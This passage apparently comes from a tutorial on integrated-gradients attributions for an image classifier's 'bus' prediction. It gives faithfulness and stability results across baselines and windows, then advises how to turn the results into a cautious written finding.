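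| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Covering the top 20 IG cells lowers the logit by 9.1 with the mean colour and 7.4 with inpainting. Covering 20 random cells lowers it by 2.2 and 0.6. The noise baselines share 15 of their top 20 cells with a mean-colour baseline and 9 with a blurred one (σ = 20). The 48-pixel window shares 16 with a 32-pixel window and 15 with a 64-pixel one. The two fills share 14. |
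| 10. Known weaknesses | Noise and partly covered images are unlike the training data. The attributions do not predict the effect of small changes to the photograph. |

A written finding should follow from the whole table. If the wheels and the front of the bus are among the top cells with every setting, the researcher can report that the network relies on them. If the smooth yellow side of the bus ranks highly with the noise and mean-colour baselines but not with the blurred one, it probably matters for its colour, because a blurred copy keeps the yellow. The researcher should name the baselines that support this finding. If the road ranks highly only with the mean-colour baseline, the researcher should list its importance as unresolved.
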